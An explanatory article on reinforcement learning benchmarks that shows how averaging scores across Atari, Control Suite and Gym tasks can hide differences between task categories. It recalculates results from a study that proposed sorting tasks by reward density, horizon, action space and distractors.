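# Reporting reinforcement learning results by task category: reward density, horizon, action space and distractors

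## What is a control benchmark, and how are many tasks turned into one score?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Researchers use benchmarks to compare methods, where a method is a learning algorithm with its network and settings. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as a few dozen old video games or a collection of simulated robots, and a rule for scoring them. Each method usually gets one score, its average over all the tasks.

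The tasks in that average can differ greatly in how often they give reward, from almost every step to hardly ever, and in how far ahead the agent must plan, from a fraction of a second to much longer. An alternative to the single average is to sort the tasks by properties like these and report a score for each group.

### Agents, rewards and returns

At each step, the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action. The environment (the game or simulated world) then moves to a new state and returns a number, called the reward. The agent chooses actions using its policy, which gives each action a probability in each state. If the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, the setup is a Markov decision process.

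An episode is one playthrough, from reset to game over, or a fixed number of steps in a robot task. The return is the sum of the rewards in it. During training, most methods maximise a discounted version of that sum:

discounted return = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. At the common value of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one, and a reward 500 steps away for less than 1%. Published scores use the undiscounted sum of rewards, so methods are trained on one objective and scored on another. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, wants papers to make this mismatch explicit by stating both discount factors. The mismatch seems to help in practice, since agents generally get better undiscounted scores when they train on discounted ones, according to Machado, Bellemare and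 colleagues (2017) in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*.

The agent can receive the state as a short list of variables, such as joint angles and speeds, or as pixels, the picture on the screen. For the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, *Improving Sample Efficiency in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Images* (2019) lists 5 numbers for the first form and an 84 by 84 pixel colour image, or 21,168 numbers, for the second. A single image doesn't show motion, so researchers usually give the agent the last three or four frames together.

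### How the main families of methods learn

Value-based methods estimate the return that would follow each available action and take the action with the highest estimate. DQN (deep Q-network), which applied neural networks to Atari games in 2015, works this way. Rainbow combines several later improvements to DQN in one agent.

Actor-critic methods train a critic network that estimates returns and an actor network that uses those estimates to adjust the policy. TD3 trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates. SAC (soft actor-critic) adds a bonus for keeping the policy random, which encourages the agent to explore.

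World-model methods learn to predict what the environment will do next. *Model Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues, 2019) introduced an early one called SimPLe. Its agent plays the real game, a video model learns from that play to predict the next frame and reward, and the policy then trains inside the video model. After 15 rounds of this loop, the agent has had about 100,000 interactions with the real game and 15.2 million with the simulated one. Dreamer also trains on predicted outcomes, but it predicts them in a compressed internal space instead of as pictures. TD-MPC uses its model to plan a short way ahead before each action and relies on a value estimate for what comes after.

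Researchers can also add a representation loss, an extra training target that pushes a method's network to compress its input into useful features. A reconstruction loss trains the network to rebuild the input from the compressed version, a contrastive loss trains it to match two altered copies of the same image among copies of other images, and a self-predictive loss trains it to predict its own compressed description of the next state. MR.Q, introduced in *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues, 2025), learns features by predicting rewards and next states, an approach borrowed from world models, but it never uses those predictions to plan or to generate training experience.

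An algorithm's settings matter as much as the family it belongs to. Fujimoto and colleagues compare the usual settings for Rainbow and TD3. TD3's learning rate is 16 times Rainbow's, and Rainbow waits 8,000 steps between updates of a helper network that TD3 effectively refreshes every 200 steps. A result reported for "Rainbow" therefore applies to Rainbow with one particular set of values.

### The benchmarks

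In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) turned an emulator of the Atari 2600 console into a test bed for learning agents. The agent receives the game screen, 160 by 210 pixels at 60 frames a second, and chooses among up to 18 joystick actions. The reward is the change in the game's score. Most papers now report 57 games, though Machado and colleagues used 60. The usual budget is 200 million frames per game, about 38 days of continuous play. Agents normally repeat each action for four frames, so they make 50 million decisions per game.

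The original Atari console had no source of randomness, so an agent could do well by memorising a sequence of button presses. Machado and colleagues demonstrated this with the Brute, an algorithm that does little more than memorise such sequences, which averaged 6,909 points on the game Asterix. When they made the emulator repeat the previous action 25% of the time, which they call sticky actions, the Brute's score fell to 308 while DQN's barely changed. Many later papers use sticky actions, so two Atari results are comparable only if both use them or neither does.

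Kaiser and colleagues introduced a smaller version, now known as Atari 100k, which has 26 games and allows 100,000 decisions in each. That is about two hours of play per game, or one five-hundredth of the usual data. It is still in use, and *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) compares its methods on it.

*DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018) introduced the standard set of tasks for simulated robots, with 28 benchmark tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Each action is a list of real numbers between −1 and 1, one for each motor. The cart and pole needs 1 number, a running cheetah 6 and a humanoid 21. The agent can learn from state variables or from pixels, and this choice can greatly affect its score. In the suite's first baselines, an actor-critic method called D4PG scored 931 out of 1,000 on humanoid walking from state variables and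 2.6 from pixels, although it did well at balancing the pole either way.

The 28 tasks are not always the same ones. Fujimoto and colleagues also report 28 Control Suite tasks, but they leave out six of the originals, including both swimmers, and add six that use a simulated dog and a generic four-legged robot. *dm_control* (2020), the paper for a later release of the software, describes both of these newer bodies, and each action for the dog consists of 38 numbers.

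Gym locomotion is the oldest of the robot task sets still widely used. Papers typically report five of its tasks: Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper, Humanoid and Walker2d. In each, an agent learns to move a simulated body using state variables as input.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Input | Actions | Common training budget per task | Raw score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | 57 to 60 games | Pixels | Up to 18 discrete | 200 million frames | Game points |
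| Atari 100k | 26 games | Pixels | Up to 18 discrete | 400,000 frames | Game points |
| Control Suite | 28 | State variables or pixels | 1 to 38 real numbers | 1 million simulator steps (Fujimoto and colleagues); 100 million (Tassa and colleagues) | 0 to 1,000 |
| Gym locomotion | 5 | State variables | Real numbers | 1 million simulator steps | No common scale |

The amount of training also varies within a benchmark. Fujimoto and colleagues train on the full Atari set for 10 million frames, a twentieth of the usual amount, so an Atari score means little without the number of frames.

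### From episode returns to one number

The first step is to turn many episodes into one score per run, where a run is one complete training of a method on a task from one random seed. Machado and colleagues average the last 100 episodes of training. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, average 100 new episodes run after training ends. Other researchers have reported the best score the agent reached at any point during training, which makes unstable methods look better than they are. This choice can determine which method scores higher. The published scores for CURL, a method for Atari 100k, were best scores of this kind. When Agarwal and colleagues scored an older method, DER, the same way, its scores were far above CURL's.

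The second step is normalisation. Game points are not a common currency: a perfectly good score is about 30 in Freeway, where the player walks a chicken across a road, and many thousands in Asterix. In a plain average of points Freeway would hardly register. The usual remedy for Atari is the human-normalised score:

human-normalised score = (method's score − random play's score) / (human score − random play's score)

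A human-normalized score is 0 for random play and 1 for the human reference. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* uses the same formula but expresses the score as a percentage, with a professional games tester as the human reference.

This example uses DQN's scores on five games, which Machado and colleagues measured with sticky actions after 50 million frames, and the reference scores that Fujimoto and colleagues list. In Asterix, DQN scored 3,123, random play scores 210 and the human 8,503.3. The normalised score is (3,123 − 210) / (8,503.3 − 210) = 2,913 / 8,293.3, or 0.35, which means DQN covered about a third of the distance from random play to the human.

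| Game | Random play | Human | DQN | Human-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 210.0 | 8,503.3 | 3,123 | 0.35 |
| Beam Rider | 363.9 | 16,926.5 | 4,552 | 0.25 |
| Freeway | 0.0 | 29.6 | 31.6 | 1.07 |
| Seaquest | 68.4 | 42,054.7 | 1,431 | 0.03 |
| Space Invaders | 148.0 | 1,668.7 | 687 | 0.35 |

The third step combines the normalised scores from all M tasks, with N runs each, into one aggregate score. Traditionally, papers average the runs within each task and then take the mean or median of the M results. For the five games above, the mean is 0.41 and the median is 0.35. Many recent papers, including *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, instead use the interquartile mean, which pools all M × N scores, drops the lowest and highest quarters and averages the rest.

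"Human" scores deserve some suspicion because they come from particular people playing under particular conditions. Later papers copy the numbers but disagree on their source. Fujimoto and colleagues credit their reference scores to a 2016 paper by Wang and colleagues, while *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) credits matching values to the 2015 DQN paper. The scores also depend heavily on who played. Bellemare and colleagues used a beginner, who averaged 156 points in Seaquest against 108 for their random agent. With those reference scores, DQN's 1,431 points become a normalised score of about 28, instead of 0.03. The comparison is rough because the playing conditions differed, but that is unlikely to account for the whole gap. Bellemare and colleagues also warned that people often play without trying to maximise their score.

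Researchers can combine Control Suite scores without a human baseline. Every reward lies between 0 and 1 and every episode lasts 1,000 steps, so returns fall between 0 and 1,000, and researchers can average them directly or divide by 1,000 first. The highest achievable return still varies by task. *dm_control* treats any score below 800 as clearly suboptimal, but Tassa and colleagues thought that their best agent on the acrobot (a two-link pendulum with one motor), which scored under 600, was probably near the limit because swinging the pendulum up takes so much of the episode.

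Gym's scores have no shared range, and *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (2021) found that papers rarely normalised them. Fujimoto and colleagues do so by putting TD3 in the human's place:

TD3-normalised score = (method's score − random play's score) / (TD3's score − random play's score)

On Humanoid, random play scores 120, TD3 5,165 and MR.Q 10,223, so MR.Q's normalised score is 2.00. On Hopper it is 0.83, and the mean over the five tasks is 1.46. A score of 1 means matching TD3 here but matching the human tester on Atari, so averaging across the two benchmarks would mix units.

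### Four properties of a task

Each of these averages either weights all tasks equally or sets each task's weight according to the spread of its scores. Neither weighting depends on the kind of task. Four properties can distinguish the tasks: reward density, horizon, action space and distractors.

Reward density is how often a task gives informative reward. The ball-in-cup task in the Control Suite has sparse reward because the agent receives 1 while the ball is in the cup and 0 otherwise.

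Horizon is how far ahead an agent must look to act well. In Seaquest, for example, the player's submarine has to pick up a swimmer and get back to the surface before the air runs out.

The action space is the set of actions available to the agent. It is either a finite list, like the joystick moves in Space Invaders, or a range of real numbers, like the values of the humanoid's 21 motor commands.

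A distractor is content in the input that has no bearing on the task, such as an unrelated video playing behind the running cheetah.

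## How can an average hide which method is better?

An overall mean depends on how well a method does on each kind of task and on how many tasks of each kind the benchmark contains. The task counts have nothing to do with the method, but they can determine which of two methods has the higher mean.

### The mix of tasks sets the weights

Suppose a benchmark has M tasks, of which M₁ have dense reward and M₂ have sparse reward. Let S₁ and S₂ be a method's mean scores on the dense and sparse tasks. The dense scores add up to M₁ × S₁ and the sparse scores to M₂ × S₂. Adding the two totals and dividing by M gives

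overall mean = (M₁/M) × S₁ + (M₂/M) × S₂

The formula works for any number of categories, with one term for each, as long as every task belongs to exactly one category. Each category's mean is weighted by its share of the tasks.

Here is an invented example. Method A scores 0.80 on dense tasks and 0.10 on sparse ones. Method B scores 0.70 on dense tasks and 0.50 on sparse ones. With seven dense and three sparse tasks, A's overall mean is 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.59, and B's is 0.7 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.64. Changing the mix changes the winner, although both methods perform exactly as before:

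| Benchmark of 10 tasks | Method A | Method B | Higher mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 dense, 3 sparse | 0.59 | 0.64 | B |
| 8 dense, 2 sparse | 0.66 | 0.66 | Tie |
| 9 dense, 1 sparse | 0.73 | 0.68 | A |

A leads by 0.10 on each dense task and trails by 0.40 on each sparse one, so four dense tasks offset one sparse task. The averages are therefore equal when 80% of the tasks are dense.

People rarely choose these weights deliberately, so the weights depend on which tasks ended up in the benchmark. Castro sees an advantage in the fact that commercial designers made the Atari games to entertain people, because this keeps reinforcement learning researchers from building their own biases into the tasks. But because the games were designed for entertainment, the share of them with sparse rewards also has no particular connection to how common sparse rewards are in the problems where someone might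 use the method.

### What a mean can and cannot conceal

The formula also limits how misleading a mean can be. When two methods run on the same tasks, the difference between their overall means is

overall difference = (M₁/M) × (dense difference) + (M₂/M) × (sparse difference)

If A has the higher mean in every category, every term on the right is positive, so A also has the higher overall mean when tasks are weighted equally.

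If A has the higher overall mean, we know only that it leads in at least one category. It could trail in all the others. In the benchmark with nine dense tasks, for example, A leads by 0.05, but its score on the sparse task is a fifth of B's.

The guarantee also requires both methods to run on the same tasks. Take a third method, C, that scores 0.75 on dense tasks and 0.05 on sparse ones, which is worse than A on both. If A runs on seven dense and three sparse tasks in one paper, and C runs on nine dense and one sparse in another, A averages 0.59 and C averages 0.68. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It can happen with Atari results because, as Castro points out, researchers often run only some of the games to save computing time, and they don't all pick the same ones.

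### The guarantee fails for medians

Suppose a benchmark has two categories of three tasks each, and two methods get these scores:

| | Category 1 | Median | Category 2 | Median | Overall median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0, 2, 2 | 2 | 0, 8, 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Method B | 1.9, 1.9, 10 | 1.9 | 7, 7, 10 | 7 | 7 |

A has the higher median in both categories, but B has the higher overall median, 7 to 2. Four of A's six scores are 2 or lower, so its overall median is 2. Only two of B's six scores are below 7, so its overall median is 7. An overall median doesn't have to be close to the median of each category.

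The category medians, rather than the overall median, may be the misleading numbers here. B has the higher mean in both categories, 4.6 to 1.3 in the first and 8.0 to 5.3 in the second. A scores zero on one task in each category, a third of all the tasks, but the category medians don't reflect this, so someone who reported only those medians would recommend A.

Interquartile means can reverse in the same way. If each category gets a fourth task, on which A scores 2 in the first category and 8 in the second, and B scores 1.9 and 7, then A has the higher interquartile mean in both categories, 2 to 1.9 and 8 to 7, but the lower one overall, 3.5 to 5.7. So switching from the mean to a more robust statistic loses the guarantee that a method leading in every category also leads overall.

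### What each statistic responds to

Researchers still have good reasons to use the other statistics, because a few huge scores can dominate a mean. Agarwal and colleagues found that DreamerV2 and M-IQN had human-normalised scores above 50 on the game James Bond. In a mean over their 55 games, a score of 50 on one game adds 0.91, as much as matching the human reference on 50 other games.

In the first Atari comparisons, Bellemare and colleagues found that a method called LSH looked far better than its rivals on average only because of its score on one game, Zaxxon. Comparing the medians made this clear. On Atari 100k, the games that can inflate the mean are Breakout, Boxing and Krull, which *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* describes as relatively easy for agents to master.

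Limiting the range of scores keeps any one task from dominating the average. Bellemare and colleagues also tried rescaling each game so that scores ran from 0 to 1 across the methods they were comparing, and Control Suite scores already have a fixed range. But if 80% of the tasks have dense rewards, those tasks still get 80% of the weight in the average.

The median has the opposite weakness. It depends on the size of only the middle one or two scores, and every other score matters only for which side of the middle it falls on. On 57 games the median is the 29th highest score, so a method could score zero on the 28 games below it, or double its scores on the 28 games above it, and keep the same median. A category that makes up less than half of the benchmark can therefore improve or collapse without changing the median.

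The interquartile mean, a compromise between the mean and the median, averages the middle half of the scores. Unlike the median, it falls sharply when a method fails on nearly half the tasks. Agarwal and colleagues recommend it over the median partly for this reason and partly because it gives narrower confidence intervals from the same number of runs.

But the lowest quarter of the scores can be an entire category. Methods A and B from the first example could each be run once per task on a benchmark of nine dense tasks and three sparse ones, with every task getting its category's score. For both methods, the three sparse scores are the lowest of the twelve, so the interquartile mean drops them along with three dense scores and averages the remaining six dense scores. A then has the higher interquartile mean (0.80 to 0.70), even though B has the higher mean (0.65 to 0.63) and scores five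 times as much on the sparse tasks.

The same thing can happen on a larger scale in Atari. With 57 games and five runs per game, there are 285 runs, and the interquartile mean drops the lowest 71. A method's runs on its 14 worst games could all be among them. Raising the scores on those games from zero to a modest level would then leave the interquartile mean unchanged, unless the improvement was big enough to move some of those runs into the middle half.

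The interquartile mean also drops each method's own lowest and highest runs, so two methods that fail on different games are averaged over different sets of games. The comparison is then between each method's typical runs, which may come from different kinds of task.

*SUN* (2026), a paper on how agents explore, compares several methods by coverage, which measures how much of an environment the agent reaches. One version of the paper's own method ranks second by interquartile mean but fifth by median. This version collapses on some seeds of the two hardest mazes, and on one of them the standard deviation of its scores exceeds their mean. The interquartile mean drops the collapsed runs, but the median uses each task's average over runs, so a few collapsed runs lower that task's score. AdaGoal, a weak but stable rival method, does better by median than by interquartile mean.

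| Statistic | What moves it | What it can miss | Does a method that leads in every category always lead overall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Every score, in proportion to its size | That one or two huge scores account for the lead | Yes, on the same tasks |
| Median | The middle one or two tasks | Failure on almost half of the tasks | No |
| Interquartile mean | The middle half of all runs | Failure or modest progress on a category that falls in the lowest quarter | No |

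These differences affect published rankings. When Agarwal and colleagues compared eight methods on 55 Atari games, the order depended on the statistic, although some of the methods' confidence intervals overlapped. The most informative disagreement involved a fourth statistic, the optimality gap, which is the average amount by which a method falls short of the human score, with no credit for exceeding it. Newer methods generally had higher medians and interquartile means, but they seemed to do worse on games where agents were still below human level.

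Agarwal and colleagues also plotted performance profiles, which show the share of runs that exceed each possible score. IQN, another successor to DQN, had a larger share of runs than Rainbow above thresholds of 2 or more (at least twice the human score), while Rainbow had the larger share at thresholds below 2. A single average can't show both that IQN looks better for reaching very high scores and that Rainbow looks better for reaching a reasonable level on as many games as possible.

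### How much the choice of Atari games matters

Even a method with a clear overall lead usually loses on some games. MeanQ-BBF, the ensemble method in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, has an interquartile mean 34% higher than that of the single-agent Scaled BBF. It beats Scaled BBF on 19 of the 26 Atari 100k games, but beats the original BBF on only 15. BBF would probably rank first on a benchmark made up mostly of the other 11 games.

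Castro trained DQN and Rainbow with five seeds per game and calculated their human-normalised interquartile means over several subsets of Atari games. The order of the two methods changed with the subset, even though Rainbow builds on DQN and might be expected to win on almost any reasonable set of games. Castro writes that the ranking "can dramatically change".

This is good evidence that the choice of games can reverse a well-known result, but weaker evidence of how often that happens, because a few chosen subsets don't show what would happen with a typical one. Castro also didn't sort the games by a property such as reward density, so the comparison can't explain why Rainbow loses its lead. Castro concludes that researchers should pay less attention to aggregate scores and more to individual games.

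One response to the subset problem is to choose the games more carefully. Castro discusses Atari-5 and Atari-10, which Aitchison and colleagues selected statistically so that results on five or ten games would predict the ranking on the full set. This reduces the compute needed for experiments and gives researchers a common subset. But the more closely a subset reproduces the full ranking, the more closely it reproduces the weights behind that ranking, so if sparse-reward games have little influence on the full average, they will have little influence on the subset's average too.

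*Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the ranking of agents varies between Atari games. It takes published scores on 57 games for eight agents, including random play, a human expert and several deep reinforcement learning algorithms, and ranks the agents on each game. It then finds the consensus ranking, the one that differs least, on average, from the 57 game rankings.

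The Kendall-tau distance measures disagreement between two rankings by counting the pairs of agents they put in opposite orders. Eight agents make 28 pairs, so the distance runs from 0 to 28, and two unrelated rankings would differ on 14 pairs on average. On 15 of the 57 games, the ranking differed from the consensus on at least eight pairs, more than half the average for unrelated rankings. The learning algorithms may disagree more than this count suggests, because random play, one of the eight agents, presumably comes last on most games, which fixes the order of seven of the 28 pairs.

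On about a quarter of Atari games, these agents would rank quite differently than they do on Atari as a whole. Lanctot and colleagues warn that tilting the mix toward any of these 15 games could make the consensus much harder to find. It would take an analysis by category, not just a count, to tell whether those games have sparse rewards, long horizons or anything else in common.

In the same paper, Lanctot and colleagues simulated an evaluation in which scores arrive one noisy sample at a time, and tested 16 procedures for turning these samples into a ranking. Plain averaging came last on the Atari data. Over 10,000 rounds, its ranking differed from the consensus on an average of about seven of the 28 pairs of agents. The best procedure, which treats each comparison of two agents on a game somewhat like a vote, differed on less than one. Huge scores can't explain this gap, because the researchers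 had already rescaled every game to run from 0 to 100.

The consensus ranking counts only who beat whom on each game, while a mean also counts by how much. Some disagreement between them is inevitable and doesn't show that the mean is wrong. For example, an agent that narrowly beats another on 30 games and loses badly to it on 27 can rank higher by consensus but have a lower mean. Plain averaging was also among the best procedures on synthetic data, both when the tasks mostly agreed with each other and when they disagreed more, so disagreement between tasks can't fully explain its poor result on Atari. Lanctot and colleagues conclude only that in some domains evaluators may need to be careful when they combine scores across tasks.

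### Overall gains that contain losses

The weighted-average formula applies to changes in scores as well as to scores. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used it in *One to More, More to One* to study software agents, which are language models that fix problems in code repositories by reading files, editing them and running tests. They trained a model by reinforcement learning on 6,723 tasks and tested it on 618 other tasks at many points during training. They sorted the test tasks into three categories: services, data and security (221 tasks); user-facing applications (201); and systems and tools (196).

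During training, the model sometimes improved overall while getting worse in one of the categories, a pattern Zhao and colleagues call a category see-saw. Averaged over 50 checkpoints, the overall success rate rose 1.13 percentage points above the starting model's, while the category that gained least at each checkpoint rose 0.08 points. Training on equal numbers of tasks from each category didn't narrow the gap between these two gains, which averaged 1.18 points instead of 1.05.

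Some of this gap is probably noise, because the lowest of three noisy measurements will usually be below their average even if the true gains are identical. Across three rounds of testing, the final model's category scores had standard deviations of 1.1 to 1.4 points, about the size of the gap. The final model gained 3.02, 2.32 and 3.23 points in the three categories and 2.86 points overall, so the average hid no loss on these tasks. A researcher who looked only at the finished model would have missed the see-saw but would still have been right about the result.

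A second test set, SWE-bench Pro V2, gives a clearer example. Across its 642 tasks, the trained model and the starting model had almost the same success rate, at 81.57% and 81.62%. On the 51 tasks that the benchmark's makers single out as hard, the trained model succeeded in 49 of 153 attempts (32.03%) and the starting model in 57 of 153 (37.25%). The trained model did about 0.4 points better on the other 591 tasks, which was enough to cancel its loss of more than five points on the hard ones. The difference on the hard tasks is suggestive, but it amounts to only eight attempts.

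The third example is weaker evidence than it looks. Zhao and colleagues later trained a separate expert for each category and combined the experts into one model. This model beat the starting model by 3.89 points on 300 tasks in several programming languages, but its score fell by 1.23 points on the 27 tasks that fitted none of the three categories. With three attempts at each of the 27 tasks, that drop is one fewer success out of 81 attempts.

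Category means can also hide losses on some tasks. When Zhao and colleagues trained their first set of category experts, the average success rate on the training tasks rose in every category, by 4.6 to 7.3 points. But the rate for individual tasks rose on 1,108 of the 2,769, stayed the same on 822 and fell on 839. Each task's rate typically comes from only four attempts, so chance must account for many of the changes in both directions.

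## What did the study that proposed these categories find?

*Learning Representations for Pixel-Based Control* (Tomar, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) studied representation losses and proposed sorting tasks by reward density, horizon, action space and distractors. Many such losses had worked well in the papers that introduced them, but each paper had used different tasks, so it was hard to tell which parts of a method mattered. Tomar and colleagues found that the parts that mattered differed from one group of tasks to another. They concluded that researchers should say a method is better on, for example, dense-reward, short-horizon tasks, rather than better on a benchmark.

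*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published the study in 2023 with a more modest abstract. In the 2021 abstract, Tomar and colleagues introduced a simple baseline that "can learn meaningful representations", but in the 2023 abstract they only "start by exploring" it. The sentence calling finer categories "crucial" for evaluating algorithms didn't change. The numbers below come from the 2021 version.

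### A baseline with two predictions

The baseline adds two predictions to an ordinary agent. An encoder network compresses the current images into a list of 50 numbers, s. A transition network P takes s and the action a and predicts the compressed version of the next images, s′. A reward network R then predicts the reward r from that prediction. The extra loss is

loss = (s′ − P(s, a))² + (r − R(P(s, a)))²

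The two terms of the loss have equal weight. Tomar and colleagues added this loss to SAC for robot tasks and, for Atari, to DER, a version of Rainbow tuned to learn from little data. The baseline has no reconstruction loss, contrastive loss or data augmentation.

The reward term keeps the encoder from turning every image into the same 50 numbers. If it did that, the transition network could predict the next state perfectly and the first term would be zero, but nothing could predict a changing reward from those numbers, so the second term would stay large. When Tomar and colleagues removed the reward prediction, the representation did collapse this way and scores fell. Removing the transition prediction lowered scores only slightly on most tasks.

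Scores also fell when Tomar and colleagues replaced the reward network with a single linear layer. They suspect that a linear layer pushes the encoder to keep only what determines the reward. A walking robot's reward, for example, may depend on how its centre of mass moves, but the agent also needs the joint angles to choose its actions.

*Learning Representations for Pixel-based Control* also tests training the transition network to match the critic's estimate of future return instead of the next compressed state. This version averaged 0.36 on the robot tasks, compared with 0.42 for the baseline. Without reward prediction, it averaged 0.23. It probably did worse than the baseline because the critic's estimates are poor early in training, especially with distractors, which makes them a noisy target.

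### The tasks and the eight categories

The main experiments used six Control Suite tasks: cartpole swingup, cheetah run, finger spin, hopper hop, reacher easy and walker walk. Tomar and colleagues replaced the plain background with videos of driving cars, which could differ between training and testing. They trained for 500,000 steps and averaged five runs per task. They also used 25 of the 26 Atari 100k games, all except Gopher, without added distractors. The study took about 1,500 experiments, equivalent to roughly four years of computing on one graphics processor.

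They compared the baseline with five families of methods:

- **Plain agents** have no representation loss. They include DER, SAC and two methods that only add data augmentation, RAD (for SAC) and DrQ (for DQN).
- **Metric losses**, as in DBC, give similar descriptions to situations that lead to similar rewards.
- **Contrastive losses** are represented by CURL.
- **Self-predictive losses**, which the paper calls non-contrastive, are represented by SPR. SPR predicts several steps ahead and also uses augmentation.
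- **Reconstruction losses** are represented by Dreamer and by TIA, which extends Dreamer to separate the robot from the background.

Tomar and colleagues compared the families across eight categories in a chart but gave no table of the underlying numbers. The Atari leaders in the table below are based on mean human-normalised scores recalculated from their per-game results, excluding Dreamer, which had a larger training budget. The Control Suite leaders come from their written findings.

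| Category | Tasks | Reward | Video background | Augmentation | Families with no result | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 7 Atari games | Dense | No | None | Metric | Self-predictive and baseline, both 0.16 |
| C2 | The same 7 games | Dense | No | Shift and intensity | Metric, reconstruction | Self-predictive, 0.21 using the full SPR |
| C3 | 16 other Atari games | "Dense+" | No | None | Metric | Self-predictive, 0.99 |
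| C4 | 6 control tasks | Dense | Yes | None | None | Baseline, about level with self-predictive |
| C5 | The same 6 tasks | Dense | Yes | Crop | Metric, self-predictive, reconstruction | Baseline and plain agent (RAD), about level |
| C6 | The same 6 tasks | Dense | Yes | Flip | Metric, contrastive, self-predictive, reconstruction | Baseline |
| C7 | Ball in cup | Sparse | Yes | None | Metric, self-predictive | No family named in the text |
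| C8 | 5 of the 6 tasks | Dense | No | None | Self-predictive | Reconstruction (Dreamer) |

The Atari groups come from a 2016 taxonomy of exploration difficulty, in which the seven "dense" games are hard to explore and the 16 "Dense+" games are easier. The two sparse-reward games in the set, Freeway and Private Eye, don't appear in any of the eight categories.

The table covers five families and eight categories, but 14 of the 40 combinations have no result. Metric losses appear in only two categories, and C4 is the only category with results for every family.

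The eight categories contain only five kinds of task, because some differ only in augmentation, which is part of the method. C1 and C2 use the same games, and C4, C5 and C6 use the same robot tasks with the same kind of background.

Some entries don't match their categories either. Tomar and colleagues list SPR without augmentation under C2, which is meant to include augmentation, and the full SPR under C3, which is meant to exclude it. This affects the ranking, because SPR without augmentation averages 0.42 on the C3 games, behind CURL's 0.49. CURL doesn't fit C3 either, since augmentation is part of its method.

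### What moving backgrounds did to the rankings

Dreamer did best on the robot tasks with a plain background. With driving videos behind the robot, it failed completely on some tasks and did worse than the baseline on most of the others. A reconstruction loss covers the whole image, so the network has to encode the passing cars as well as the robot.

Dreamer and the baseline differ in many ways, so this comparison alone can't show that reconstruction caused the gap in scores. But when Tomar and colleagues added a reconstruction loss to the baseline and changed nothing else, its scores also fell. Reconstructing only the robot, against a black background, worked much better than full reconstruction, although it still failed on reacher easy. This version requires knowing which pixels belong to the robot, which is rarely possible outside a simulator.

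Reconstruction is more useful when reward is sparse. If an agent receives zero reward for a long time, the reward network can be accurate by always predicting zero, and the encoder can collapse. Reconstruction gives the encoder something else to learn from. On the ball-in-cup task, reconstructing only the relevant parts of the image was enough for good results. This evidence comes from one task, and Tomar and colleagues say it is still an open question how to identify the relevant parts.

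The second finding concerns random cropping, which trains the agent on 84 by 84 pixel windows taken from a 100 by 100 pixel image. The robot is always in the middle of the picture, so cropping removes background but never the robot. To test whether this explained its success, Tomar and colleagues moved the robot off-centre and, separately, zoomed the camera out. These are the average scores for RAD on cheetah run and walker walk:

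| Augmentation | Standard view | Robot off-centre | Camera zoomed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop | 0.34 ± 0.14 | 0.30 ± 0.08 | 0.23 ± 0.10 |
| Flip | 0.27 ± 0.08 | 0.29 ± 0.07 | 0.23 ± 0.07 |

Cropping lost its lead over flipping once the robot was no longer large and central. Tomar and colleagues call the drop in cropping's score drastic, but the fall from 0.34 to 0.23 is smaller than the uncertainty on the first score alone. Zooming out could also make the task harder for any method because the robot appears smaller, and flipping got worse too.

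Their claim that cropping also amounts to having no distractors looks too strong. In *The Distracting Control Suite* (2021), RAD averaged about 640 out of 1,000 on the same two tasks without distractors, after the same number of steps. If Tomar and colleagues' scores are returns divided by 1,000, cropping reached only about half that score, although differences between the two setups may explain part of the gap.

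On the distracting robot tasks, replacing the baseline's transition loss with a contrastive version lowered its scores, and DBC, the metric method, also did worse than the baseline. An SPR-style loss gave little or no improvement on these tasks, although SPR was the best method overall on Atari.

### Recalculating SPR's lead over DER

The study's most direct evidence about reward density is its comparison of SPR and DER. Tomar and colleagues report that SPR's lead over DER on the full set of 25 Atari games "decreases drastically" on the seven dense-reward games. Readers can check this in the paper's per-game table.

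The DER and SPR scores in that table are identical to those in *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations* (2020), the paper that introduced SPR. That paper also lists the standard random and human scores, which give these human-normalised scores for the seven games:

| Game | Random play | Human | DER | SPR | DER, normalised | SPR, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
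| Alien | 227.8 | 7,127.7 | 739.9 | 801.5 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Amidar | 5.8 | 1,719.5 | 188.6 | 176.3 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Bank Heist | 14.2 | 753.1 | 51.0 | 380.9 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Frostbite | 65.2 | 4,334.7 | 866.8 | 1,821.5 | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| Hero | 1,027.0 | 30,826.4 | 6,857.0 | 7,019.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Ms Pacman | 307.3 | 6,951.6 | 1,204.1 | 1,313.2 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Qbert | 163.9 | 13,455.0 | 1,152.9 | 669.1 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
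| Mean | | | | | 0.12 | 0.21 |

SPR leads DER by 0.09 on the dense games, much less than its lead of 0.43 on all 25 games. But SPR still scores 1.8 times as much as DER on the dense games, compared with 2.4 times overall. Both methods score low on the dense games, which leaves less room for a large absolute gap.

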